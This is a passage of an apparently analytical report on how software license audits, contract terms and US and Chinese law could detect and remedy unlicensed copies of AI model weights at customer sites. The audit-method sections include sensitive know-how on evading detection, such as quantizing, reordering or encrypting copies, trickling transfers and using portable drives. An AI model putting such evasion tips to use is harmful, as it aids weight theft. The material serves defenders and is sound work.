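$$B = \sum_j p_j \max(0,\; I_j - E_j)$$

Suppose a company owns 500 standard licenses at $200 each and 100 professional licenses at $1,000 each. The audit finds 450 standard and 180 professional installations. The company is 80 professional licenses short, so the formula gives $80,000. But it has 50 unused standard licenses and may argue that it should get credit for them. It would then owe the $800 difference for 50 upgrades and the full price for the other 30 licenses, or $70,000 in total. The contract may not specify which calculation applies.

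Most of the arguing happens at this stage. The consulting firm EY advises customers that they may know things about their own systems that an auditor doesn't, and that a vendor deciding whether to waive a finding considers whether anyone used the software. Most audits presumably end in a private payment, often as part of a larger purchase. Those that reach court are usually disputes over how to count the licenses required.

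### Who counts as a user

Quest Software, which makes tools for managing databases, audited Nike in January 2017 under a license agreement from 2001. In its complaint, Quest Software (2018) alleged that Nike had installed far more than it had licensed and had used pirated license keys. Quest asked for $15,646,191.55, and Nike offered $348,664.74.

Nike let the accounting firm Deloitte run scripts on its systems. The ITAM Review's *Nike hit back at Quest* describes Nike's complaint that the scripts listed everyone who could reach a server with Quest's software on it, including security staff who had no reason to use it. Nike then made its own list of people who had run the software without a license. Quest's total also included four years of interest at 9%, charges for free and trial versions, and triple fees for the allegedly pirated copies.

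The audit clause required Nike to pay for "all such unauthorized users", and each side interpreted "users" in its own favor. Nike also denied using pirated keys, and argued that its contract, unlike those of some other Quest customers, did not forbid keys from elsewhere. During the dispute, Quest refused to renew maintenance, which Nike said was meant to force it to pay. Later filings were confidential, and the outcome never became public. Neither figure is therefore a reliable measure of what the audit found.

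The same question decided SAP's case against the drinks company Diageo in London. Diageo had used SAP's business software since 2004 and paid by the number of "Named Users", people authorized to access the software directly or indirectly. From around 2011, Diageo introduced two systems built on another company's platform. Customers used one to place orders they had previously phoned in to a call center, and Diageo's sales staff used the other. Both systems exchanged messages with the SAP software. According to RPC's *Software licensing* (2017), SAP claimed £54,503,578 in extra fees, and Diageo had paid it between £50 million and £61 million in total up to November 2015.

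Diageo argued that the separate fee it paid for SAP's messaging software covered this traffic. Computer Weekly's *High Court rules for SAP against Diageo in indirect licensing case* reports that the judge rejected this "gatekeeper" argument and held that people who used the new systems needed SAP licenses. She did not yet decide how much Diageo owed. A bank that uses a licensed AI model in a chat service for its own customers could face the same dispute, so the developer should state in the contract whether those customers count as users.

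SAP also asked for access to its software on Diageo's equipment so that it could check the usage itself, but the court refused because Diageo had already supplied the usage information that the agreement required. This part of the ruling matters more for copied weights, because a right to usage figures may not include a right to search a customer's storage for copies. A developer that wants to do so needs a clause that explicitly allows it.

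### What surveys report

Audits are common, at least among large companies. Flexera's *State of ITAM Report* (2026) surveyed 512 people who manage IT assets, and 48% said their organization had been through an audit or received notice of one in the past year. Of those, 64% named Microsoft and 50% named Oracle. Over three years, 44% of organizations spent more than $1 million on audits, and 13% spent $5 million or more.

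Flexera, whose license manager the Navy was supposed to use for Bitmanagement's program, sells license management tools and help with audits, so it benefits if customers worry about audits. The respondents came from an independent panel, but 53% worked for organizations with more than 10,000 employees, so the figures probably overstate how often smaller companies face an audit. Even if the sample were random, the 48% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. The three-year spending figure looks stable, since Flexera's *2025 State of ITAM Report* (2025) put it at 45% with 506 respondents. But "spending on audits" can include staff time and consultants as well as payments to vendors, so the figure doesn't show how much unlicensed use the audits found.

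LicenseFortress' *The Rising Cost of Software Compliance* (2025) reports that 52% of organizations had outside help with audits, up from 34% in 2023, and that 95% of respondents found such help useful in reducing what they owed. LicenseFortress sells this help, so the 95% figure deserves some skepticism.

Only 36% of organizations told Flexera they had complete visibility into their IT assets, down seven points in a year, and just 31% said they could see what AI software they had. Many honest customers would therefore be unable to answer an auditor's questions about copies of a model.

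### How vendors learn of extra copies

Vendors often suspect unlicensed use before an audit begins, and in several large disputes they had learned of it from the customer. Apptricity sold the US Army software for tracking troops and supplies. The Army had paid to use it on five servers and on a number of individual devices, with reports of that number ranging from 150 to thousands. At a planning event in 2009, an Army program director mentioned that thousands of devices were running the software. Business Insider, citing the BBC, reports that Apptricity employees were in the audience.

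Apptricity calculated that the Army had installed its software on 93 servers and more than 9,000 devices without paying, according to TorrentFreak's *U.S. Government Caught Pirating Military Software, Settles For $50 Million*. The Army does not seem to have considered the number of devices secret. Apptricity demanded about $224.5 million. At the article's prices of $1.35 million per server and $5,000 per device, the copies come to only about $171 million, so the claim presumably included other charges such as maintenance. The government settled for $50 million, which also covered future use, according to Managing IP's *US government pays $50 million settlement for pirated software*.

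VMware, which makes software for running virtual machines, says it learned of unlicensed copies at Siemens from a support request. CIO Dive reports that Siemens asked to renew its support and attached a list that included thousands of copies VMware says Siemens never bought. VMware sued in March 2025. Techzine's *Early win VMware in lawsuit against Siemens* reports that VMware also alleges Siemens refused an audit. The early win concerned only whether an American court could hear the case, so the allegations about licenses remain unproven.

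Trade groups rely more on informants. Redmond Channel Partner wrote that BSA investigations generally begin with a tip from an employee. A vendor can strengthen the tip by pointing out that the company has bought suspiciously few licenses for its size. Robert Scott, a lawyer who has represented hundreds of companies in BSA cases, gave a similar account in TorrentFreak's *BSA Pays Disgruntled Employees to Rat on ‘Pirating’ Bosses*. The BSA received more than 2,500 confidential reports a year from the United States in the late 2000s, and about 77% of the informants worked in IT, according to Digital Engineering's *Manufacturing and Engineering Among Top 10 Victims of Software Piracy*.

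Figures from the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), another trade group, show that many informants no longer worked for the company they reported. The share was more than 59% in 2010, according to Computerwoche's *Software association paid $57K in 2010 to piracy whistleblowers*. In 2005 it was more than three quarters. The SIIA advertised rewards of up to $200,000 that year, but SC Magazine's *Organization reports more than 350 software piracy cases in 2005* puts the average reward at $2,270. Scott objected that rewards attract people with a grudge, such as a fired employee. Tips from such people can still be true, but the grudge is a good reason to check them before accusing anybody.

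None of this shows what percentage of audits start with an informant, and vendors that audit customers routinely may not need a tip. The nearest solid figure is for workplace fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) studied 2,402 cases for its 2026 report, and tips uncovered 43% of them, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). More than half of the tips came from employees, so employees' tips uncovered at least a fifth of all cases. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) also put the share from tips at 43%, more than three times that of the next most common detection method. In an older edition that The American Genius describes, external audits uncovered 3% of frauds, and 7% were discovered by accident.

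These percentages cover only detected frauds, and an external audit examines a company's accounts rather than searching for unlicensed software. Tips should also be rarer for copied weights, because one administrator can copy a model alone in under a minute, and the few people who could report the copy may be the ones who made it. By contrast, a whole IT department can see thousands of unlicensed installations, and a typical fraud in the 2026 study lasted 12 months before detection, which gave colleagues time to notice.

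### A count that missed nearly everything

The dispute over TETRA, the military health records program, shows what can happen when the customer counts its own usage. The Department of Defense had made the vendor, 4DD, switch off the program's tracking feature for security reasons. In August 2014, 4DD told the department that it was using about 68 more processor cores than it had licensed. The department agreed to a "true-up", in which the two sides would reconcile the numbers and the department would pay the difference.

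Less than two weeks later, the project's chief engineer signed an order to delete cloned copies of TETRA from the department's test center, except in the one environment the department had paid for. The order described the matter as a license issue, and nobody told 4DD. Another order in November covered the remaining copies there. As Bruggink (2019) recounts in *4DD Holdings, LLC v. USA*, the department then reported 64 cores at the test center and 168 extra cores on development servers. The official responsible later testified that she had given 64 because the department had bought that many, and that she had "no idea" how many were really in use.

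4DD asked for $24,000 per extra core and accepted $10,447 in March 2015. After 4DD sued that August, the department shredded the test center's hard drives. It later erased or destroyed most of the 34 laptops its contractor had returned. The official who handled the laptops said it had not occurred to her that they mattered.

According to *4DD Holdings, LLC v. US* (Hughes, 2026), the trial court eventually found that the government had exceeded its license by 290,334 cores. The true-up had found 168, about 1/1,700 of the court's figure. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because the true-up covered cores in use, while the court's figure appears to include backups and other short-lived copies. Still, 168 was not an accurate count under any reasonable definition. The trial court also penalized the government about $1.1 million for destroying evidence, either intentionally or negligently.

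Audits work much better when the unlicensed use is still going on and the customer needs records of it for its own work. Diageo couldn't run its ordering system without knowing who had an account. A company that has too many users or has installed the wrong edition leaves evidence on every machine involved, and its IT staff may not know there is anything to hide. Some evidence also survives by accident. Quest said that entering a pirated key left behind a file path that an auditor could find later.

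Someone who deliberately copies a model can avoid nearly all of this. They can take the file out of the building the same day without installing anything or creating user accounts, so an audit that counts users would still find the correct number.

### An audit for weights

An audit for copied weights would have to search for files and for traces of copying. The TETRA case suggests three precautions. The contract should require the customer to stop deleting logs, backups and virtual machines as soon as it receives notice of an audit. The auditor, not the customer, should collect the data. The audit should also cover contractors, since much of the unlicensed copying of TETRA took place in a contractor's laboratory.

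The search that takes the least work uses file hashes. The auditor hashes the licensed weight file and compares the result with the hash of every large file on the customer's storage. At 5 GB per second, reading a petabyte takes about 56 hours. An exact match is practically conclusive, but changing a single bit of the file changes the hash completely, so the search misses copies that have been saved in a different format, split, compressed or quantized.

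The auditor can get further by hashing each weight matrix separately, which ignores the file format, or by comparing the weights themselves. The customer's licensed copy can serve as the reference, so the developer doesn't have to bring another. The auditor can take a million weights from the same positions in both files and compute their correlation. It should be close to zero for unrelated models, typically within a few thousandths, and close to 1 for a 4-bit version of the same model.

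| What the copier did to the file | Hash of the whole file | Hash of each matrix | Comparison of the numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renamed it | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Saved it in another format | Misses it | Usually finds it | Finds it |
| Quantized it to 4 bits | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |
| Trained all the weights further | Misses it | Misses it | Usually finds it |
| Put it in an encrypted archive | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

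Reordering the weights also defeats a simple position-by-position comparison, although an auditor can still identify the file by a watermark designed to survive reordering. An encrypted archive looks like random data. The auditor can see that it is large and ask the customer to open it, but a company may have hundreds of encrypted backups.

A search only covers the storage that the auditor knows about, so the next step is an inventory. The auditor compares the disks, tapes and servers on site with purchase and disposal records, and asks about anything missing. The inventory should include the licensed model's backups, because someone could easily copy the model from an old backup without touching the live system. It should also include GPUs, so that the auditor can ask what each one is used for and send the developer's fingerprint questions to any other language model on the network. This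 could find a copy that a cheating customer runs in-house, but not one on a drive at somebody's home.

Access logs can show the copying itself. The serving software reads the whole weight file each time it starts, so an auditor can check the number of reads against the number of starts, much as an ordinary audit checks installations against licenses. If eight servers each started 12 times in a year and a weekly backup also read the file, the auditor would expect 148 complete reads, and any more would need an explanation. This works only if the customer recorded every read and nobody edited the log. The count would also stay at 148 if an administrator copied the weights from a backup or from a server's memory.

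The logs may also have been deleted. Common Linux systems start a new general log every week and by default keep only the last four old ones. Their more detailed audit log, which can record who opened a file, keeps about 40 MB by default, and a busy server can fill that within days. The card industry's rules require companies to keep 12 months of logs for systems that handle payment cards, but nothing extends this requirement to a model server. A developer should therefore put the retention period in the contract, and preferably have the logs copied to a machine that the model's administrators can't change.

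Records of outbound traffic show how much data each machine sent and where, even if the content was encrypted. A 35 GB transfer from a model server, which normally sends short text answers, should stand out. Someone could hide the transfer much better by first moving the file to an ordinary file server, since 35 GB is less than 2% of the daily traffic of a company that sends 2 TB a day. Sending 500 MB a day would take 70 days and attract even less attention. Copying the file to a portable drive leaves no network record, though the operating system may have logged that someone connected the drive.

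Finally, the auditor should separately interview the administrators who run the model and offer them a confidential way to get in touch afterward. They know which test machines exist and who once needed a temporary copy, and a careless employee may reveal it. Former employees deserve particular attention because many of the SIIA's informants had left the companies they reported, but an audit clause doesn't oblige them to talk. The developer could offer much larger rewards than the few thousand dollars the SIIA typically paid, because a leading model is worth far more than unlicensed office software.

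Many customers would resist such an audit. A bank that keeps a model on-premises to protect its clients' data won't want outsiders reading its disks. A neutral auditor could instead run a program that reports only matches, once the bank's staff have inspected it. Nike apparently did not inspect Deloitte's scripts in this way. At a classified site, the auditors would need clearances, and the customer might reasonably insist on using its own auditors.

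### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 2% chance that someone at a site has copied the weights in the past year. It audits the site once a year, and the site keeps its logs for 90 days. If a copy was equally likely to be made on any day of the year, there is about a 25% chance that the relevant log still exists at the time of the audit. If the auditor would notice the evidence in 40% of those cases, and nothing else in the audit would reveal the copying, the audit has about a 10% chance of detecting a copy that was made.

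The audit finds nothing. Assuming that it never raises false alarms, the chance of a copy is now

$$P(\text{copy} \mid \text{clean audit}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.98} \approx 1.8\%$$

The estimate has barely moved. With an audit that finds 90% of copies, the 0.9 in the formula becomes 0.1, and the result is about 0.2%:

| Chance that the audit finds a copy | Chance of a copy after a clean audit |
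| --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.8% |
| 40% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 0.2% |

The 40% row shows what the developer would get by having the site keep its logs for a full year. That change costs little and helps more than any number of extra questions about who uses the model. Reaching 90% would be much harder because the audit would have to find most of the copies taken out of the building on a portable drive. The record of software audits gives no reason to think this is realistic against someone who tries to hide a copy.

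Repeating a weak audit may not help either. If each audit had a separate 10% chance of finding a given copy, ten clean audits would lower the 2% estimate to about 0.7%. But if one copy in ten is on the customer's storage, where any audit would find it, and the other nine are where the auditor never looks, the first clean audit lowers the estimate to 1.8% and the next nine don't lower it further.

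A suspicious finding needs similar care. Suppose 5% of honest sites have an unexplained read of the weight file in their logs, perhaps because an engineer restored a backup and forgot to record it. If audits find such a read at 10% of the sites where someone made a copy, finding one raises the developer's estimate that a copy was made there from 2% to only about 4%. If audits find one at 90% of those sites, the estimate rises to about 27%. That justifies a much closer look at the site, but an innocent explanation is still more likely.

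## Contract duties, legal claims and compelled disclosure

Between audits, the developer depends on the reports the customer has promised to provide. If the customer does not provide them, a court can order it to hand over records, but the developer needs some evidence before it can sue.

### What the contracts require

Mistral, Cohere and NVIDIA publish standard terms for products that run on customers' own machines. Large customers may negotiate different ones.

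Mistral AI (2026) requires direct customers to immediately report any "suspected or actual" unauthorized access to its products or their weights. The report must describe the nature and impact of the incident, when it happened, which product it affected, and what the customer is doing about it. The customer must then take, at its own expense, any steps Mistral reasonably requests.

Customers who buy through a cloud company or a reseller accept a different contract, Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026). Those with access to the weights must protect them at least as strictly as their own secrets of similar sensitivity. Mistral also states in the contract that it uses measures such as watermarking to make each model traceable, but that these give it no access to "that specific copy". This wording suggests that each customer's copy has its own mark, which Mistral never confirmed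 in the Miqu case.

Cohere's *Client License Agreement*, last updated in July 2026, makes the customer solely responsible for the security of its environment. The customer has to keep Cohere's products confidential, but the agreement doesn't require it to report a breach. The agreement applies to customers who buy through a reseller, and the reseller's terms might add a duty to report.

NVIDIA (2026) asks customers to report known or suspected security incidents immediately. The clause appears in a section on usernames and passwords, so a customer might read it as covering stolen logins more than stolen model files.

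| | Mistral, through partners | Cohere | NVIDIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying | No extracting anything except the model's answers | No passing the products to third parties | No copying beyond what the license allows, and no bypassing encryption |
| Security | As strict as for the customer's own similar secrets | Customer solely responsible | Same care as for the customer's own secrets, and at least reasonable care |
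| Report of a breach | Immediately | Not required | Immediately |
| Deletion at the end | Within seven days | Within five days | Promptly |
| Certificate of deletion | Required | On request | On request |

A certificate of deletion is weak evidence that no copy remains. The person who signs it may not know about an old backup or an engineer's test copy, and a cheating customer would sign it anyway. It is still worth having because a false certificate would help the developer in a later lawsuit.

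Two of NVIDIA's terms would be a poor fit for a closed model. The duty to protect confidential information ends five years after disclosure, and a recipient may keep archival copies if its retention policy requires them. Another clause requires the customer to destroy all copies of the software when the license ends, but a developer's contract should state clearly which clause applies to the weights.

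NVIDIA's liability terms are more useful. They treat the acts of a customer's staff as the customer's own, so an employee's leak would count as a breach by the customer. They normally cap each side's liability for a paid product at a year's fees, but lift the cap for breaches of confidentiality and of the license restrictions. A developer needs that exception because a leading model can be worth far more than one customer's annual fee.

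Promises of "reasonable" care are hard to check. A contract could instead name specific controls, which an auditor can verify more easily. RAND's list of controls includes role-based access, a central inventory of models, a separate network segment, and badges and guards.

A developer's safety framework, which sets out how it will manage risks from its models, may also cover partners' sites. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to document how models under its stricter security standard would meet that standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. This requirement bound Anthropic but didn't oblige customers to report anything. The introduction to Cohere's framework (Cohere, 2025) mentions on-premises installation as one of the ways the company delivers its models. Cohere's license leaves the security of those sites to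 the customer.

### When an intruder takes the weights

A customer can report an intrusion only after discovering it. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on the security company's investigations of attacks in 2025. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in 14%. The median time from break-in to discovery was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. According to an article on longform.social, the median was nine days when the victim found the intruder and 25 when an outsider did. Copying a model takes far less time than any of these medians.

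State attackers usually stay hidden much longer. Mandiant's median espionage intrusion went undetected for 122 days, long enough to send the weights out slowly. The median was the same for North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities and so start as insiders. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor, lasted 393 days on average. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, and some attackers wipe them, so a victim may find the intruder but not be able to tell what they took.

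These figures probably understate how long state intruders stay hidden, because they include only intrusions that someone eventually found. If a third of espionage intrusions are never discovered, the true median is the time within which three quarters of the rest were found. If more than half are never discovered, there is no median discovery time.

For the developer to hear about a theft, the customer has to find the intruder, realize that the intruder may have reached the weights, and report it. The chance of all three is

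$$P(\text{report}) = P(\text{found}) \times P(\text{connected to the weights} \mid \text{found}) \times P(\text{reported} \mid \text{connected})$$

If the three probabilities were 60%, 50% and 80%, which are invented values, the developer would hear about 24% of thefts. If the developer initially saw a 5% chance that an intruder had copied the weights, a year without a report would lower that only to about 3.8%.

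The contract can improve the second step by requiring a report whenever an intruder reaches a machine that holds the weights, even if nobody knows whether the intruder took anything. Mistral's terms for direct customers come close, since they cover suspected access. The weights clause in its partner contract covers only actual access or disclosure, though a general confidentiality clause adds incidents that "may result in" either. If the second value rose from 50% to 90%, the developer would hear about 43% of thefts.

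### Contract and trade secret claims

If the developer suspects the customer of copying the weights, breach of contract is the simplest claim. The developer has to prove what the customer promised, that the customer broke the promise and what the loss was, but it doesn't have to prove that the law treats weights as property.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that American copyright law increasingly undermines contract terms against copying, because it overrides some state-law claims that duplicate its protections. The paper focuses mainly on terms that developers impose on the general public. A signed contract that also requires secrecy, security measures and notice of breaches should be safer, because copyright law contains no equivalent duties.

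Trade secret law is the main protection for the weights themselves. According to the American chapter of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), by the law firm Sidley Austin, the information must have economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out, and the owner must take reasonable measures to keep it secret. The closed weights of a valuable model should easily meet the first requirement.

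Whether the developer took reasonable measures to keep the weights secret depends on how it delivered them. Chambers mentions tiered access, encryption, monitoring for extraction and contractual protections as typical measures. Encryption can therefore help the developer in court even if it failed to stop a thief. A developer that handed over unencrypted files, never used its audit right and ignored an earlier leak would have a weaker case. But the law requires only reasonable measures, so the developer doesn't have to show that it could have stopped a state attacker.

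How the defendant got the model also matters. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* notes that American law treats reverse engineering of a publicly available product as a proper way to learn a secret. Someone who trains an imitation on a model's answers might rely on that rule, though a customer's contract may forbid such training. A customer who copies the weight files in breach of a duty of secrecy has a much weaker defense.

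If the developer wins a trade secret claim, it can recover its loss, the defendant's gain or a reasonable royalty, plus extra damages for willful and malicious conduct. But trade secret protection lasts only while the information stays secret. If someone posts the weights and the developer leaves them online, as Mistral did with Miqu, the developer can still sue the leaker but will struggle to convince a court that the files remain confidential.

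### Does copyright protect weights?

Copyright would let the developer sue people who never signed a contract, but it may not cover model weights. Chambers considers protection unlikely and reports that, as of mid-2026, no American court had directly established it.

The main objection to copyright in model weights is that copyright requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court confirmed that a work generated solely by AI has no copyright. That case was about a picture, but Henderson and Lemley apply similar reasoning to weights. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process then sets the billions of numbers. Henderson and Lemley also argue that weights are functional, and American copyright excludes methods of operation. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the online edition of the *Texas Law Review*, adds that weights are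 neither expressive works nor discrete inventions.

The best argument for copyright protection compares weights with compiled software. A compiled program is also a long string of numbers that people can't read, and copying it literally is an infringement. Someone who steals a model copies the whole file, whereas defendants in the leading cases on functional software usually copied only an interface and wrote the rest themselves. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge this argument, and Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* makes the same comparison. But weights, unlike compiled code, are not translated from a program that humans wrote.

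A developer could reply that its staff made creative choices in selecting the data, algorithms and settings. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether such choices are enough for authorship. It also considers treating weights as a compressed copy of the training data. That theory would mostly help the writers and artists whose work is in the data, and AI companies have argued against it when those people sued them.

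The objections seem stronger under current American law, mainly because the human choices in training are far removed from the individual weights. The answer may differ elsewhere, because the European Union has a separate database right that rewards investment, and British law recognizes an author for computer-generated works.

A Chinese court has protected a model under unfair-competition law rather than copyright law. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had trained a model that turns people in photos and videos into animated characters, and accused Yiruike, the maker of a rival app, of copying it. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin on March 31, 2025. According to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025), the court compared the two models, found their architecture and some of their internal data largely identical, and noted that Yiruike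 offered no evidence of substantial differences. China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025) reports that China's highest court later included the dispute in a list meant to help judges rule consistently.

Even if an American court accepted copyright in weights, the developer would generally have to register an American work before suing, and registration requires a deposit that becomes at least partly public. Mondaq's *Can You Keep an AI Secret?* warns that the public part loses its status as a trade secret. Statutory damages are also small for a model, at no more than $150,000 per work, and a court might well count a whole model as one work. To recover more, the developer would probably have to prove its actual loss or the infringer's profits.

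### Why the circumvention claim depends on the answer

The American ban on circumventing technical protection applies to measures that control access to copyrighted works. If copyright doesn't cover model weights, breaking encryption that guards only the weights may not violate the ban.

The serving software is different because human programmers wrote it. Cadence could therefore bring a circumvention claim against Yunjing, which had allegedly cracked the license check on a copyrighted program. A customer who disables the license check in a model package risks the same claim. But a customer who reads decrypted weights from memory and runs them with vLLM can argue that they never bypassed anything that protected the software. A developer could try to answer this by encrypting the software and weights together, so that anyone who broke the encryption would unlock both. No court appears to have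 ruled on that argument.

Recent cases about training data give some idea of which measures count as technological protection measures. In December 2025 a court dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had circumvented its robots.txt files, which ask automated visitors to stay away from parts of a website. Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025) explains that the court did not consider such a file to be one. A no-copying notice in a model package would presumably not qualify either.

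Sony Music had more success in April 2026 with its claim that Uncharted Labs, an AI music company, had circumvented YouTube's protections. internetcases' *AI model training case raising DMCA anticircumvention issues moves forward* reports that the court found it plausible that the protections controlled access to copyrighted works, but waited for more facts before deciding how to classify them technically. Encryption with a secret key is more clearly an access control than robots.txt is, so a model developer's main difficulty would be showing that the encryption protected a copyrighted work.

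### How a lawsuit produces evidence

Once a lawsuit is under way in an American court, each side can demand documents from the other, question witnesses under oath and ask to inspect computers. Chambers notes that this process, called discovery, can reach source code, logs and, where relevant, model weights. The demands must be proportionate to the dispute.

A developer that suspected a customer of running an unlicensed copy could ask for access logs, backup records, GPU receipts and messages between administrators. It could also ask for the suspect model's weights and compare them with its own. An expert could examine copies of disks, which often retain traces of deleted files or previously connected drives. In the Sunlune case, such an examination found thousands more unauthorized uses than Synopsys had alleged from its phone-home reports. Questioning under oath may work better than an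 auditor's interview, because a witness who lies risks prosecution.

Courts can also order third parties to produce evidence. A developer whose weights appeared on Hugging Face could sue the unknown uploader and ask the court for a subpoena, an order requiring the site to hand over account details and network addresses. Those records might identify an employee, or they might show only a throwaway account.

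Both sides have to preserve relevant evidence, including logs that their systems would normally overwrite, and a court can penalize a party that fails to do so. Courts also routinely restrict who may see confidential material, sometimes to only lawyers and experts. These limits partly address a bank's objection to letting a developer search its disks. They also protect the developer, which may have to produce its own weights for the comparison.

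Discovery is a good way to prove a well-founded suspicion, but a developer can't use it to search for copies that nobody suspects. An American complaint has to state enough facts to make the claim plausible, and the lawyer who signs it certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into those facts. A watermark match, a report of a breach or a detailed tip from an employee could be enough, but an unexplained fall in usage probably wouldn't be.

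A developer with good grounds for suspicion must also act before the evidence disappears. A letter of complaint may prompt a dishonest customer to delete files, and the Defense Department began deleting copies of TETRA soon after 4DD complained. American trade secret law lets a judge order a surprise seizure in extraordinary circumstances, for example if the defendant would otherwise destroy or hide the material.

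Rules on evidence differ by country, and the contract often determines which apply. Under Mistral's partner terms, disputes with American customers go to California and all others go to Paris. French procedure has no equivalent of broad American discovery, though a judge can order evidence preserved before a lawsuit if the applicant shows a legitimate reason. Under Cohere's agreement, most disputes go to Toronto, but Cohere can seek an injunction elsewhere to protect its intellectual property or confidential information.

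### Defendants who are hard to reach

A foreign thief may never appear in court. Chambers notes that American copyright law generally doesn't cover conduct entirely abroad, and that the United States belongs to no broad treaty on enforcing judgments in these cases. A developer may therefore have to sue where the copier is based. Douyin's case suggests that a Chinese court might protect a model's weights, but Douyin was a local company suing another company. A foreign developer would be much less likely to succeed against a state laboratory, which could withhold both the copy and its logs from any court.

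Governments are also harder to sue when they are the customer. NVIDIA has an addendum for US agencies that overrides its standard license wherever the two conflict. A copyright owner can sue the federal government for money, as Bitmanagement did, but can't get an order to stop the copying. American courts have held that the government is immune from circumvention claims. If copyright doesn't cover weights, the developer would have to rely mainly on its contract. The evidence may be classified, so the developer's lawyers might need security clearances to see it.

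Someone who downloads leaked weights usually has no contract with the developer, and Henderson and Lemley expect this to defeat many contract claims. A trade secret claim is possible against a company that knew, or had reason to know, that the weights were stolen, but the claim weakens as the files spread. The standard procedure for getting websites to remove material depends on a copyright claim. If weights have no copyright, sites may still comply to avoid trouble, but the developer may have little legal power over a stranger who downloads the model months after the leak and keeps using it.
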